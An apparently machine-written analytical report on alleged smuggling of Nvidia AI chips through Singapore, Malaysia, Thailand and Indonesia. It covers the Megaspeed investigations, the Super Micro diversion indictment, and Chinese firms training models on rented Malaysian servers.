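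The suspicions became public in October 2025, but most official statements date from November 2026. That month, news reports described an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed whom US officials suspect of passing information to Beijing. He resigned on 12 November. Singapore says it never investigated her for espionage. The reported affair explains the renewed attention but is not evidence of where the servers went.

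### Owners and accounts

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). In October 2025, US senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate the company. In his letter, published by his office (2025), he calls Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. The letter mostly summarises a New York Times investigation, so it doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's findings.

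Another Singapore company, Swiftdata, now owns all of Megaspeed. Swiftdata was founded in October 2023, the month BIS published the headquarters test. Tan Yong Peng, a Singapore citizen, became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later, just before the test took effect. A new Singaporean parent could have made it easier to keep buying chips, though the timing alone doesn't show that this was the purpose. Reuters did not report who owns Swiftdata, which would be more useful to know.

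It is also hard to tell who ran Megaspeed. Business filings list only two officers, Tan and a company secretary, both Singapore citizens. According to media reports, Alice Huang stopped being managing director in late 2023, but Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes her as chief executive, chairperson and one of the key controllers at the time of its investigation. Cotton's letter names a different chief executive, James Tan, a Singaporean living in Shanghai, and says most of the executives were based in China.

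Megaspeed's accounts show extraordinary growth:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | US$33 million | US$3 billion |
| Revenue | None | US$294 million |
| Loss after tax | US$21,283 | US$20 million |

The cash flow figures are harder to explain. Megaspeed spent only US$844,555 on investing activities in 2024 and raised just US$10 million from financing in 2023. A company that pays cash for servers it intends to keep would normally record the payment as investment, so Megaspeed must have acquired most of its new assets in some other way. It might have leased the servers, bought them on credit, paid for them with customers' deposits, or recorded them as inventory for resale. This matters because whoever financed billions of dollars of equipment probably had some say in where it went.

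### How much hardware it bought

The governments investigating Megaspeed have not said how many chips it bought. According to Cotton's letter, the company received billions of dollars' worth, equal to nearly 2% of the American supplier's worldwide data-centre sales in the previous year. The supplier is evidently Nvidia, whose data-centre revenue was about $115 billion in fiscal 2025, which would put Megaspeed's purchases at almost $2.3 billion.

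At $30,000 per chip, the price used earlier for Malaysia's imports, $2.3 billion would buy about 77,000 chips, or 9,600 eight-chip servers. If all of Megaspeed's US$3 billion in assets were AI servers, they would contain 100,000 chips. These estimates are rough, partly because the newest chips cost more than older ones. The $30,000 also includes a share of the server, which Nvidia often doesn't sell, so $2.3 billion of Nvidia revenue could represent more chips.

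The lower estimate of the purchases is about six times the US$390 million in the Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life case. Running 77,000 chips would take about 107 megawatts, a third of the estimated capacity Malaysia opened between January 2024 and April 2025.

Megaspeed's revenue looks low for that many chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 77,000 chips in constant use would earn US$294 million in about 80 days. Most of the chips may have started work late in 2024, Megaspeed may have charged much less than $2, or many of the chips may have been idle or somewhere else. The accounts don't show which of these explanations is right.

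Cotton's letter says the chips followed a complicated route through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. At the time, US restrictions on a listed company did not automatically apply to its separately incorporated subsidiaries, so whether the sales were lawful depends on which subsidiary was involved and what it knew about the buyer.

The letter also says that Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia once Singapore and Malaysia began cracking down on smuggling in the summer of 2025. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave another possible reason, saying that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. That would have stopped the orders even if Megaspeed had wanted to keep buying.

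### Malaysia, Indonesia and the customers

The Ministry of Home Affairs said that companies under investigation bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia "without entering the Singapore market". The servers may only have changed aircraft in Singapore, in which case they might not have counted as physical deliveries there. Even this large flow would then be consistent with Tan See Leng's figure for such deliveries, which was under 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

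Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centres and brought its own servers and AI chips into the country, according to a statement by Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, reported in AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips. According to Cotton's letter, US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The chips' owner might have been waiting for power and cooling, or preparing to ship them elsewhere.

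YTL Power, whose parent is one of Nvidia's cloud partners in Malaysia, lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in the week the scandal broke, Teoh reported. Investors were trying to work out how much of its business depended on Megaspeed.

The most serious allegation about where the chips went comes from Indonesia. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) cites an unnamed senior official who said that most of the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed companies bought had probably gone to Indonesia. He said investigators believed that much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet. According to the official, police searched the Jakarta office of PT Megaspeed International Indonesia earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request and found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no chips.

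Whether this search took place is disputed. On 17 November, *Mabes Polri-FBI Geledah Kantor Megaspeed di Jakarta, dalami Dugaan Penyelundupan Chip Nvidia* (Yunizar, 2026) reported that Indonesian police and the FBI had searched Megaspeed's Jakarta office. *Kapolri Suyudi Akui Ada Permintaan FBI, tapi Tepis Kabar Penggeledahan Kantor Megaspeed* (Yunizar, 2026), published less than an hour later, quoted the national police chief, Suyudi Ario Seto, as confirming the FBI's request but denying that any search of Megaspeed had taken place. He said the case was still under investigation.

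Even if the official is right about the racks, they are weak evidence, because Megaspeed uses another data-centre company's office in Jakarta, where nobody would expect to find thousands of working chips. Megaspeed also rents space at a data centre in Cikarang, an industrial area outside the city. Inspecting that site would be more informative, but the official's account doesn't make clear whether police went there.

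The private jets could account for only part of the alleged trade. A large business jet carries perhaps three tonnes, or about 23 servers at 130 kilograms each. Moving half of the estimated 9,600 servers would take around 200 flights. Smugglers could reduce that number by carrying only the chip boards, without the heavy cases, but mislabelled air freight would be simpler.

Less is known about who used the chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) reports an allegation that Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China. That would be very different from sending the chips to China, because before November 2026 no US rule was aimed at renting computing power to Chinese customers from abroad. Nvidia's rules also allowed such rentals. According to Teoh, Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers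 and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. Megaspeed's website still described the company as an Nvidia cloud partner in November 2026, more than a year after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

### The American and Singaporean investigations

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after it found suspicious activity while monitoring sensitive chip sales. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service began investigating possible false declarations in server purchases by several companies, including Megaspeed. The ministry's account suggests this was the same broad inquiry that led to the charges against Aperia's officers, although Reuters calls that case unrelated.

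The two governments investigated separately for about four months. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. On 24 June BIS carried out an end-use check at the company in Singapore, with Alice Huang present. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore first learned of American interest in her or Megaspeed through this check. Singapore police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport.

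In its statement, the US government calls that visit an "enforcement action" carried out with Singapore law enforcement, while the ministry calls it a "voluntary" check by BIS and treats the police interview as part of Singapore's own investigation. The difference may be partly diplomatic, since Singapore has reason to avoid appearing to enforce US export rules. After the visit, the US Justice Department took charge of the criminal investigation of Megaspeed.

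Singapore's investigation then stalled, and the ministry explained why in a statement on 12 November 2026. Police wanted to know whether the servers had left Malaysia, contrary to what the buyers had declared in Singapore. They couldn't establish this from the companies' declarations alone and needed records from the places the servers came from and went to, including information about the American supplier Super Micro.

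The ministry says Super Micro provided limited cooperation. Singapore raised this with US authorities on 7 July 2025 and asked for help. From September it repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI, but it says it has received only "limited information or assistance" about the company.

In February 2026 police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the server declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. Singapore gave her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, and barred her from returning. She got her passport back on 26 February and left that day. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

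The lack of evidence against one person doesn't clear the company, and the missing records might have supported either side. A fraud charge would still need proof of a false statement. If a buyer declared that servers were for use in Malaysia, the obvious way to disprove that is to find out where the servers went and what the buyer had planned.

The joint US statement, issued four days later, says the departments wanted to correct inaccuracies in public reporting, but it doesn't mention Super Micro or Singapore's requests for help. US prosecutors had a separate case over Super Micro servers, which may have made them reluctant to share evidence, though that is a guess. Soeriaatmadja reports that the two governments had discussed Megaspeed at a senior-level meeting in Washington and agreed to keep talking.

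### The US blacklist

On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The rule requires exporters to get a licence before supplying these companies with any item subject to the EAR, including AI chips and spare parts. BIS will normally refuse licence applications.

Three of the companies are in Singapore: Megaspeed International, its owner Swiftdata, and Apex Enterprise Solutions. The rule also lists Speedmatrix and two other companies in Malaysia, and Megaspeed's Thai company. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason as "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, and notes that the rule doesn't say any diversion took place. The listing is not a finding of guilt, because BIS can list a company on the basis of risk.

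One of the Malaysian entries is PT Megaspeed International. PT is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company, and the name closely resembles that of Megaspeed's Jakarta subsidiary. An exporter dealing with the subsidiary would be wise to treat it as listed.

*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), an article on the website ChinaTechNews, describes Apex as a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. If that is right, supplying Apex with controlled chips had already required a licence under the headquarters test since November 2023. The listing leaves unclear what business Apex had with Megaspeed.

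The blacklist will make it hard for Megaspeed to buy or repair equipment. It will have less effect on the chips the company already has, and won't help locate any that are missing.

### What inspections and a chip census could establish

CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify how it complies with export controls. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) adds that the company welcomed "appropriate scrutiny" and promised to show that it operates responsibly.

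To be useful, the census has to match machines against sales lists from Nvidia and the server makers, because Megaspeed could leave machines it no longer has off its own list. The auditors should read serial numbers electronically from running chips, since anyone can move a label. They also need to visit all the sites at about the same time, or the company could show them the same servers twice.

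The starting point matters just as much when an inspector checks only a sample. Suppose 5% of the servers are missing. If the inspector picks 50 serial numbers at random from the sales list, the chance that all 50 machines are present is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so there is a 92% chance of including at least one missing machine. Picking 50 machines from the data hall can't reveal a missing one, because every machine there is present. A supplier can therefore visit several halls, find real chips in all of them and still overlook a large diversion.

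The June 2025 check at Megaspeed in Singapore couldn't confirm that the servers were still in Malaysia, where they had gone. Officers could question Alice Huang and perhaps examine records. US officials reportedly found boxed chips in Malaysia, which is better evidence of where the hardware was, at least for those chips on that day. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, but the US statement doesn't give Nvidia's reason. Nvidia might have acted on a failed inspection or simply on the news that Commerce was asking questions.

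If a full census found nearly all the chips where Megaspeed says they are, that would be strong evidence against large-scale smuggling to China, provided the sales list was complete. If thousands were missing, the company would have to explain where they had gone, but their absence wouldn't prove that they were in China, because Megaspeed could have sold them lawfully to another company in Malaysia.

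A count in late 2026 also can't establish where the chips were in 2024 or who was using them. A 107-megawatt operation uses about as much power as a small city, so the landlord's electricity bills should show roughly when the machines were running. Customer contracts, network records and login records could show whether the users were in China.

The law firm works for Megaspeed, which may be able to keep the firm's findings confidential. The census will be much more credible if investigators can see the serial numbers and check some machines of their own choosing.

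### Malaysia's statements

In November 2026, Malaysia first said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, then promised parliament a review of chip shipments. The table draws on Teoh, AsiaOne, and Alhadjri and Zain (2026), in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*.

| Date | Speaker | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Johari Ghani, trade minister | Speedmatrix is not under investigation, because there is no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority" |
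| 13 November | MITI, his ministry | It has never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and is checking with customs whether chips left Malaysia again |
| 13 November | Anwar Ibrahim, prime minister | There has been no indication that Megaspeed moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia; the government would cooperate with foreign investigators |
| 19 November | Sim Tze Tzin, deputy trade minister | Malaysia will review whether chips were re-exported and whether the shipments complied with Malaysian law |

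These positions conflict less than they first appear to. Johari's statement that there was no investigation did not clear the company of wrongdoing, and Anwar could truthfully say that he had seen no indication of re-exports while customs was still checking for them. But the ministry did change course. It was looking for evidence three days after Johari cited a lack of it as a reason not to investigate.

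MITI's correction also said that visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine checks on the sector and did not mean that the ministry had cleared the company. It warned companies against misrepresenting their dealings with government agencies, which suggests that somebody had been describing the visits as clearance. Malaysiakini noted that the ministry didn't specify what the companies had not been cleared of.

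In Astro Awani's *Malaysia sedia bekerjasama dalam siasatan Speedmatrix jika terima permohonan rasmi* (2026), Johari says the Malaysian government would cooperate in an investigation of Speedmatrix if it received a formal request, but had not received one. Anwar said the same about Singapore and the United States. However, Singapore's ministry says it sought information from the US and "other destination jurisdictions". Malaysia was the first destination, so it would be surprising if Singapore had not approached it. Police may have made informal inquiries, or contacted an agency other than the trade ministry.

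Malaysia's police may have been ahead of its trade ministry. According to a Malaysiakini headline linked by Alhadjri and Zain, the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said police had been investigating alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025. That investigation may have concerned other companies, in which case it wouldn't contradict Johari's statement about Speedmatrix.

The customs review could find exports that Speedmatrix declared, but a smuggler would probably have described the goods falsely or declared nothing. To detect that, officials would need to compare the servers Speedmatrix imported with those still in its data halls, much as Megaspeed's lawyers are supposed to do. Malaysia's permit requirement for US AI chips began only in July 2025, so an earlier re-export with accurate papers might have broken US law without breaching that requirement.

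By 30 November, Johari had urged Nvidia to be more open about its buyers so that Malaysia could enforce its rules, and had told data-centre operators to avoid the seven companies on the US list, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026). He said Malaysia had 117 data centres, of which 55 or 56 were operating. Malaysia's regulations did not require any of them to disclose their end users.

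## US charges over Super Micro servers sold to a Southeast Asian buyer

On 19 March 2026 US prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment that goes further than any charge in Singapore by alleging that servers sold to a Southeast Asian company ended up in China. Prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Super Micro and two other men of using the Southeast Asian company as a pass-through for Chinese customers. One of the other two men pleaded guilty in October 2026. The co-founder denies the charges and is due to stand trial in March 2027.

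### The accused and the charges

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, 71 when he was charged, co-founded Super Micro more than thirty years ago. He resigned during an earlier accounting investigation, returned as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. He was also senior vice president for business development. Prosecutors describe Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, 53, as a general manager in the Taiwan office, while the company describes him as a sales manager. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, 44, was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

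Each man faced three conspiracy charges, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The most serious, conspiring to violate the law behind the EAR, carries up to 20 years in prison. The other two, conspiring to smuggle goods out of the United States and conspiring to defraud the United States, carry up to five years each. A conspiracy charge concerns the agreement to commit a crime, so prosecutors don't have to prove that every planned shipment arrived.

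The scheme allegedly began around October 2023, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). BIS announced its tighter controls that month, so the two may be connected, but this is only an inference.

### What the buyer bought and what went to China

Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian buyer, which they call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. The Department of Justice says at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. For the rest of the period it refers to "massive quantities" without a figure, so the alleged total is somewhere between $510 million and $2.5 billion. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value diverted to China.

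At $300,000 per eight-chip server and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the figures used earlier, the two sums convert as follows.

| | Sold to Company-1 | Specifically alleged to have gone to China |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $2.5 billion | At least $510 million |
| Servers | 8,300 | 1,700 |
| Chips | 67,000 | 13,600 |
| Power needed | 93 MW | 19 MW |

The real numbers are probably lower, because the indictment names Nvidia's B200 as well as the H100 and H200, and B200 servers cost more than $300,000. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" in the national press release, but of "significant quantities" in the New York prosecutors' version, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. "Hundreds" would be hard to reconcile with the $510 million unless each server cost more than half a million dollars.

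Even the lower sum is larger than the US$390 million in the Singapore case. Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If all 67,000 chips reached China, they would make up about 14% of that total, while the 13,600 chips would make up about 3%.

### Why the sale raised no licence question

Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. If Company-1 was the end user and had no Chinese parent, Super Micro could at that time lawfully sell it the servers without US government permission.

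Prosecutors allege that Company-1 was not the end user. According to the Department of Justice, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told Company-1's executives what to order. The two men therefore allegedly knew where the servers were going. On this account, the sales were exports to China from the start and needed a licence, which neither the defendants nor Super Micro had.

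Company-1's executives and the defendants allegedly supported the orders with false documents and messages that named Company-1 as the end user. They also produced false lease agreements suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Someone at Super Micro had evidently asked about this capacity. A buyer of 8,300 servers needs about 93 MW, and an unknown company claiming that much capacity should be able to show where it is. Comparing imports with capacity was inconclusive for Malaysia as a whole, but it is much more useful for a single buyer.

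After delivery, a logistics company allegedly repackaged the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

### How the checks allegedly failed

Super Micro's export compliance staff became suspicious of Company-1 more than once. Sales to Company-1 brought in nearly $100 million in the quarter to June 2024, and at one point it was Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer. The table combines accounts of the indictment from the Justice Department, Reuters and Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026).

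| Date | Check | What allegedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Super Micro audits Company-1 and pauses shipments because of the rapid rise in sales | Shipments later resume |
| April 2025 | Super Micro briefly pauses shipments again | The company quickly lifts the hold; the three weeks in which $510 million of servers go to China begin the same month |
| August 2025 | Super Micro's auditors visit Company-1's warehouse | They see non-working replicas; several days later BIS asks for a hold on all shipments |
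| December 2025 | The Commerce Department inspects servers supposedly in storage | Sun has helped set up replicas again, and makes false statements to the officer |

Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of replica servers, with labels and serial numbers, because the real ones had already gone to China. Switching on a random sample would have exposed the replicas, but counting boxes and reading labels would not have.

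Beyond the replicas, the indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds on shipments and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, according to Nonpro Archive. Company-1 also allegedly paid for one auditor's entertainment during the August visit. Better forms or more frequent audits would have helped little if the people under suspicion could influence who carried out the checks.

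BIS's request for a hold shows that its officials had doubts about Company-1 four months before the December inspection. The hold was still in force when prosecutors filed the indictment in March 2026.

### Is Company-1 a Thai company?

No US official has publicly named Company-1. In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, identified it as OBON Corp., a little-known company in Bangkok. The same people said some of its servers had gone to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, one of several end customers. Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify the report.

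OBON has not responded publicly. Bloomberg found its phone number disconnected and got no reply to an email. At its official address, a building employee confirmed that OBON staff worked there but refused to let a reporter in. Alibaba denied any business relationship with OBON, Super Micro or the brokers, and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. US authorities have not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of wrongdoing.

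Import records give some support to the identification of OBON as Company-1. OBON's imports under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply around October 2024, when Super Micro paused shipments to Company-1. They recovered in 2025, climbed in April and May, and slowed again before the August audit. The spring increase is weak evidence because many buyers in the region were hurrying to order before the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline of 15 May. The October fall is stronger evidence because it coincides with a hold on a single customer. But a customer of another supplier could have stopped buying that month for its own reasons, so the identification still depends mainly on Bloomberg's sources.

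The report was awkward for Thailand because of OBON's connection with Siam AI, the country's first official Nvidia cloud partner. In May 2024 OBON announced that it would put Nvidia servers in a small Bangkok data centre to help launch Siam AI's cloud service. Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, Siam AI's chief executive, previously ran OBON. He told Bloomberg that he had left OBON when he started Siam AI, and that Siam AI imported chips for its own use and was not involved in any smuggling. OBON's announcement came four months after Siam AI was incorporated but still named him as OBON's chief executive, so it isn't clear when he left. One person familiar with Siam AI said that OBON was among its server suppliers. If so, some of OBON's imports may have stayed in Thailand rather than been diverted.

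The alleged scheme would have been too small to detect in Thailand's trade totals. The country imported about $29 billion of goods in an average month of 2025, and $510 million is less than 2% of that.

US prosecutors do name Thailand in a separate case, in which they charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle chips and violate export controls. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, the three sought millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a California hardware company to send to China through Thailand. Bloomberg describes a thwarted scheme through Thailand, apparently this one, that US authorities unveiled in March 2026. An Nvidia spokesperson said the company's own checks helped bring the scheme to prosecution.

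The Georgia prosecutors' charges support the claim that would-be smugglers saw Thailand as a route, but they add little to the count of chips in China. The sums are far smaller than in the Super Micro case, where the alleged organisers worked for the supplier and could help an order get past its controls.

### One guilty plea and a trial in March 2027

Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty in April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported, and the judge set a trial for 2 November. Liaw was free on a $5 million bond.

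At a hearing in June, Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a subpoena from a federal grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges. The lawyer argued that the company's response could produce documents relevant to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). The court moved the trial to March 2027. Liaw has not set out a detailed public defence. If he disputes what he is alleged to have known, internal emails about Company-1 could be important evidence for either side.

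Sun changed his plea on 8 October 2026, pleading guilty to the three counts from March and a further count of conspiracy to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. His sentencing is set for September 2027, about six months after Liaw's trial. Courts often delay sentencing for a defendant who has agreed to help the prosecution, but neither side has publicly said that Sun will testify.

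Sun's guilty plea is the firmest evidence so far that servers sold to a Southeast Asian company went on to China, because he admitted helping to send them there. The plea doesn't establish the $2.5 billion or $510 million figures, and news reports don't give any quantity that he admitted to. It also doesn't prove the case against Liaw, because a jury can't treat one defendant's guilty plea as proof of another's guilt.

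Chang's position is less clear. The Justice Department called him a fugitive in March. Bloomberg reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty, but Constantin wrote in October that he had not appeared in court. Constantin's account fits better with the Justice Department's, because a defendant normally has to appear in court to enter a plea.

### Super Micro's response

Super Micro is not a defendant. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it had put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (2026), Liang, another co-founder, presented the company as a victim, writing that the alleged schemes had deceived both federal authorities and its own compliance team.

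Two independent directors then led an internal investigation, with the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and forensic accountants from AlixPartners. On 20 August Supermicro (2026) announced that they had found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" knew about the alleged scheme. They also did not find that the company had "directly sold" controlled products to known restricted parties or locations.

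Both findings are narrow. The first concerns current management, which no longer included Liaw by August. The second would be true even if everything in the indictment were true, because Super Micro's direct customer was Company-1, which was not a restricted party. The investigators examined the transactions in the indictment and those of only "a selection" of other customers who had bought restricted products. Super Micro published only a summary of the results, so outsiders can't judge how the investigators chose those customers or what they asked.

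The company also said that its compliance staff had acted in good faith. That may be right, but it is an important point to test in court, given prosecutors' allegations about a friendly auditor and paid entertainment. In May, before the investigation ended, Liang had told investors that nobody at the company was involved apart from those named in the indictment. By August, Super Micro had disciplined several employees in sales, technical support and business development, and dismissed some of them, for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. It didn't say whether their conduct was connected to Company-1.

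In 2024, after Super Micro's auditor resigned, a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls. Gerut points out that the alleged scheme was already under way at the time. The review may have missed it because it covered too few transactions.

Government inquiries continue. The grand jury subpoena covers information about Liaw and others named in the indictment, and the US securities regulator has requested documents about customers, including Company-1. In July 2026 authorities in Taiwan detained four Super Micro employees for questioning over sales to a technology company. These inquiries may not lead to charges against Super Micro, but US export law allows civil penalties even against a company that didn't know its goods were going to a banned destination.

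### What the US papers add to the Singapore case

US prosecutors name the chip models and the final destination, neither of which the Singapore police have announced. The prosecutors have charged a conspiracy to break export controls, not just fraud.

The US and Singapore allegations both involve Super Micro servers, buyers who posed as end users, and conduct that began in the autumn of 2023. But no public document links Company-1 to Aperia or Luxuriate Your Life, and US prosecutors describe a route from Taiwan to Company-1 without mentioning Singapore. The US case shows that moving servers from Southeast Asia to China, the last step suspected in the Singapore case, is feasible on a large scale, but it is not evidence that the servers in the Singapore case were sent to China.

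Prosecutors in Singapore allege that Super Micro was a victim of deception, while those in New York say that two of its senior employees organised the deception of their colleagues. If Super Micro's sales staff had also known who Li Ming's real customers were, the fraud charges against him in Singapore would be harder to prove, although lying to the compliance team could still be fraud. Nobody has publicly alleged that the sales staff knew, and Super Micro's internal records would help show whether they did.

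## Chinese AI teams that took their data to Malaysian data centres

In March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI company flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard drives in their luggage. The company was renting 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and the drives held the data for training a model there. The engineers planned to take the finished model back to China. The servers stayed in Malaysia, so the company could use advanced chips without the smuggling alleged in the Super Micro case, and probably without anyone needing a US licence.

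### The trip and the rental

The Wall Street Journal described the trip in June 2025. According to *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, the company spent several months preparing. Each engineer carried 15 drives because the company thought splitting them up was less likely to alarm Malaysian customs and immigration officers.

The company had trained a model at the Malaysian data centre before, and its Singapore subsidiary had signed that rental agreement. After Singapore began to crack down on the AI chip trade, the data-centre company asked its Chinese client to register a company in Malaysia instead, to avoid scrutiny.

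This change would have made little difference under the US headquarters test, because the ultimate parent was still the same Chinese company. But a Malaysian customer looks more ordinary in a Malaysian operator's books, and the change kept the contract out of Singapore while police there were investigating server purchases.

If each of the 300 servers held eight chips, the company was renting 2,400 chips, slightly more than the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported using for V3. The servers would need about 3.4 MW of power. DeepSeek put V3's training at roughly 2.8 million chip-hours, so with similar chips the Malaysian servers could have trained a model of that size in seven weeks. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $5.6 million, while buying the servers would cost around $90 million. Renting was therefore cheaper than buying for a single training run, regardless of export rules.

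The account depends on one newspaper's unnamed sources, and the summaries of it name neither the Chinese company nor the data centre.

### Why carry the data by air?

News reports disagree about how much data the engineers carried. Tom's Hardware reports 80 terabytes per drive, or 4,800 terabytes altogether, while *MITI Looking Into Reports Of Chinese AI Model Training In Malaysia* (Kamel, 2025) gives 80 terabytes for the whole trip. Kamel's figure is much more plausible, because the largest hard drives on sale in early 2025 held less than half of 80 terabytes. His total works out at about 1.3 terabytes per drive, an ordinary size. Each engineer may instead have carried 80 terabytes.

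Eighty terabytes is 640 trillion bits, so sending it over a business internet connection of 1 gigabit per second would take 640,000 seconds, or 7.4 days. The table compares this with other speeds and with flying the data. The transfer times assume that the link always runs at full speed, which a connection out of China might well not do.

| Total data | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second | By air, including copying |
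|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 terabytes | 74 days | 7.4 days | 18 hours | About 27 hours |
| 320 terabytes (80 per engineer) | 296 days | 30 days | 3 days | About 3 days |
| 4,800 terabytes (80 per drive) | 12 years | 444 days | 44 days | Impossible with 60 drives of the time |

The flight takes six to seven hours, and the table's estimate for the whole trip, door to door, is 12 hours. Copying the data takes longer. At 200 megabytes per second, filling a 1.3-terabyte drive takes nearly two hours. With 15 drives connected at once, copying 60 drives takes about seven and a half hours in Beijing and the same again in Malaysia. Copying one drive at a time would take more than nine days for both ends, which is slower than sending the data over the 1-gigabit link.

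The flight saved about six days on a project that had taken months to prepare, so speed alone is not a very convincing reason for the trip. Tom's Hardware adds that sending so much data online without attracting attention would have taken a long time. That explanation is more plausible, because a company that limited its traffic to 100 megabits per second would have needed ten weeks.

It is unclear whose attention the company feared. It may have worried as much about Chinese regulators, who restrict the transfer of some kinds of data abroad, as about American ones.

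Bringing the trained model back was easier than taking the data out. A trained model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly large one with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. It would fit on one small drive, or cross the same 1-gigabit link in about 20 minutes. Checks on luggage or network traffic are therefore unlikely to stop a finished model.

### What Malaysia said it would examine

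Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, responded on 18 June 2025 that it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken domestic law. The Star's *Miti probes alleged breach involving Nvidia-powered AI chips* (2025) reports that the ministry said the Strategic Trade Act did not then control servers with Nvidia chips.

According to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025), the ministry (MITI) said data centres "are free to make their own commercial decisions" but that circumventing export controls was illegal. It also offered to help other governments monitor trade in goods whose export they restrict.

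The company does not appear to have circumvented any Malaysian export control, because Malaysia's controls did not cover the servers and nobody exported them. The engineers might have broken immigration rules if they worked on visitor visas, or customs rules if they failed to declare something, but MITI did not allege either.

The closest thing to a public result came four weeks later, when the trade minister at the time said his ministry had found no evidence of chip smuggling so far and was still investigating, according to The Vibes' *MITI finds no evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025). This doesn't settle the hard-drive case, because the engineers were not accused of smuggling chips, and MITI does not appear to have published a finding about them. The day before the minister spoke, MITI had introduced a permit requirement for US AI chips leaving Malaysia, which would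 not have applied to servers that stayed there.

China's foreign ministry told AFP that it required Chinese companies to follow local laws and opposed coercing other countries into restricting their cooperation with China.

### Why renting was generally lawful

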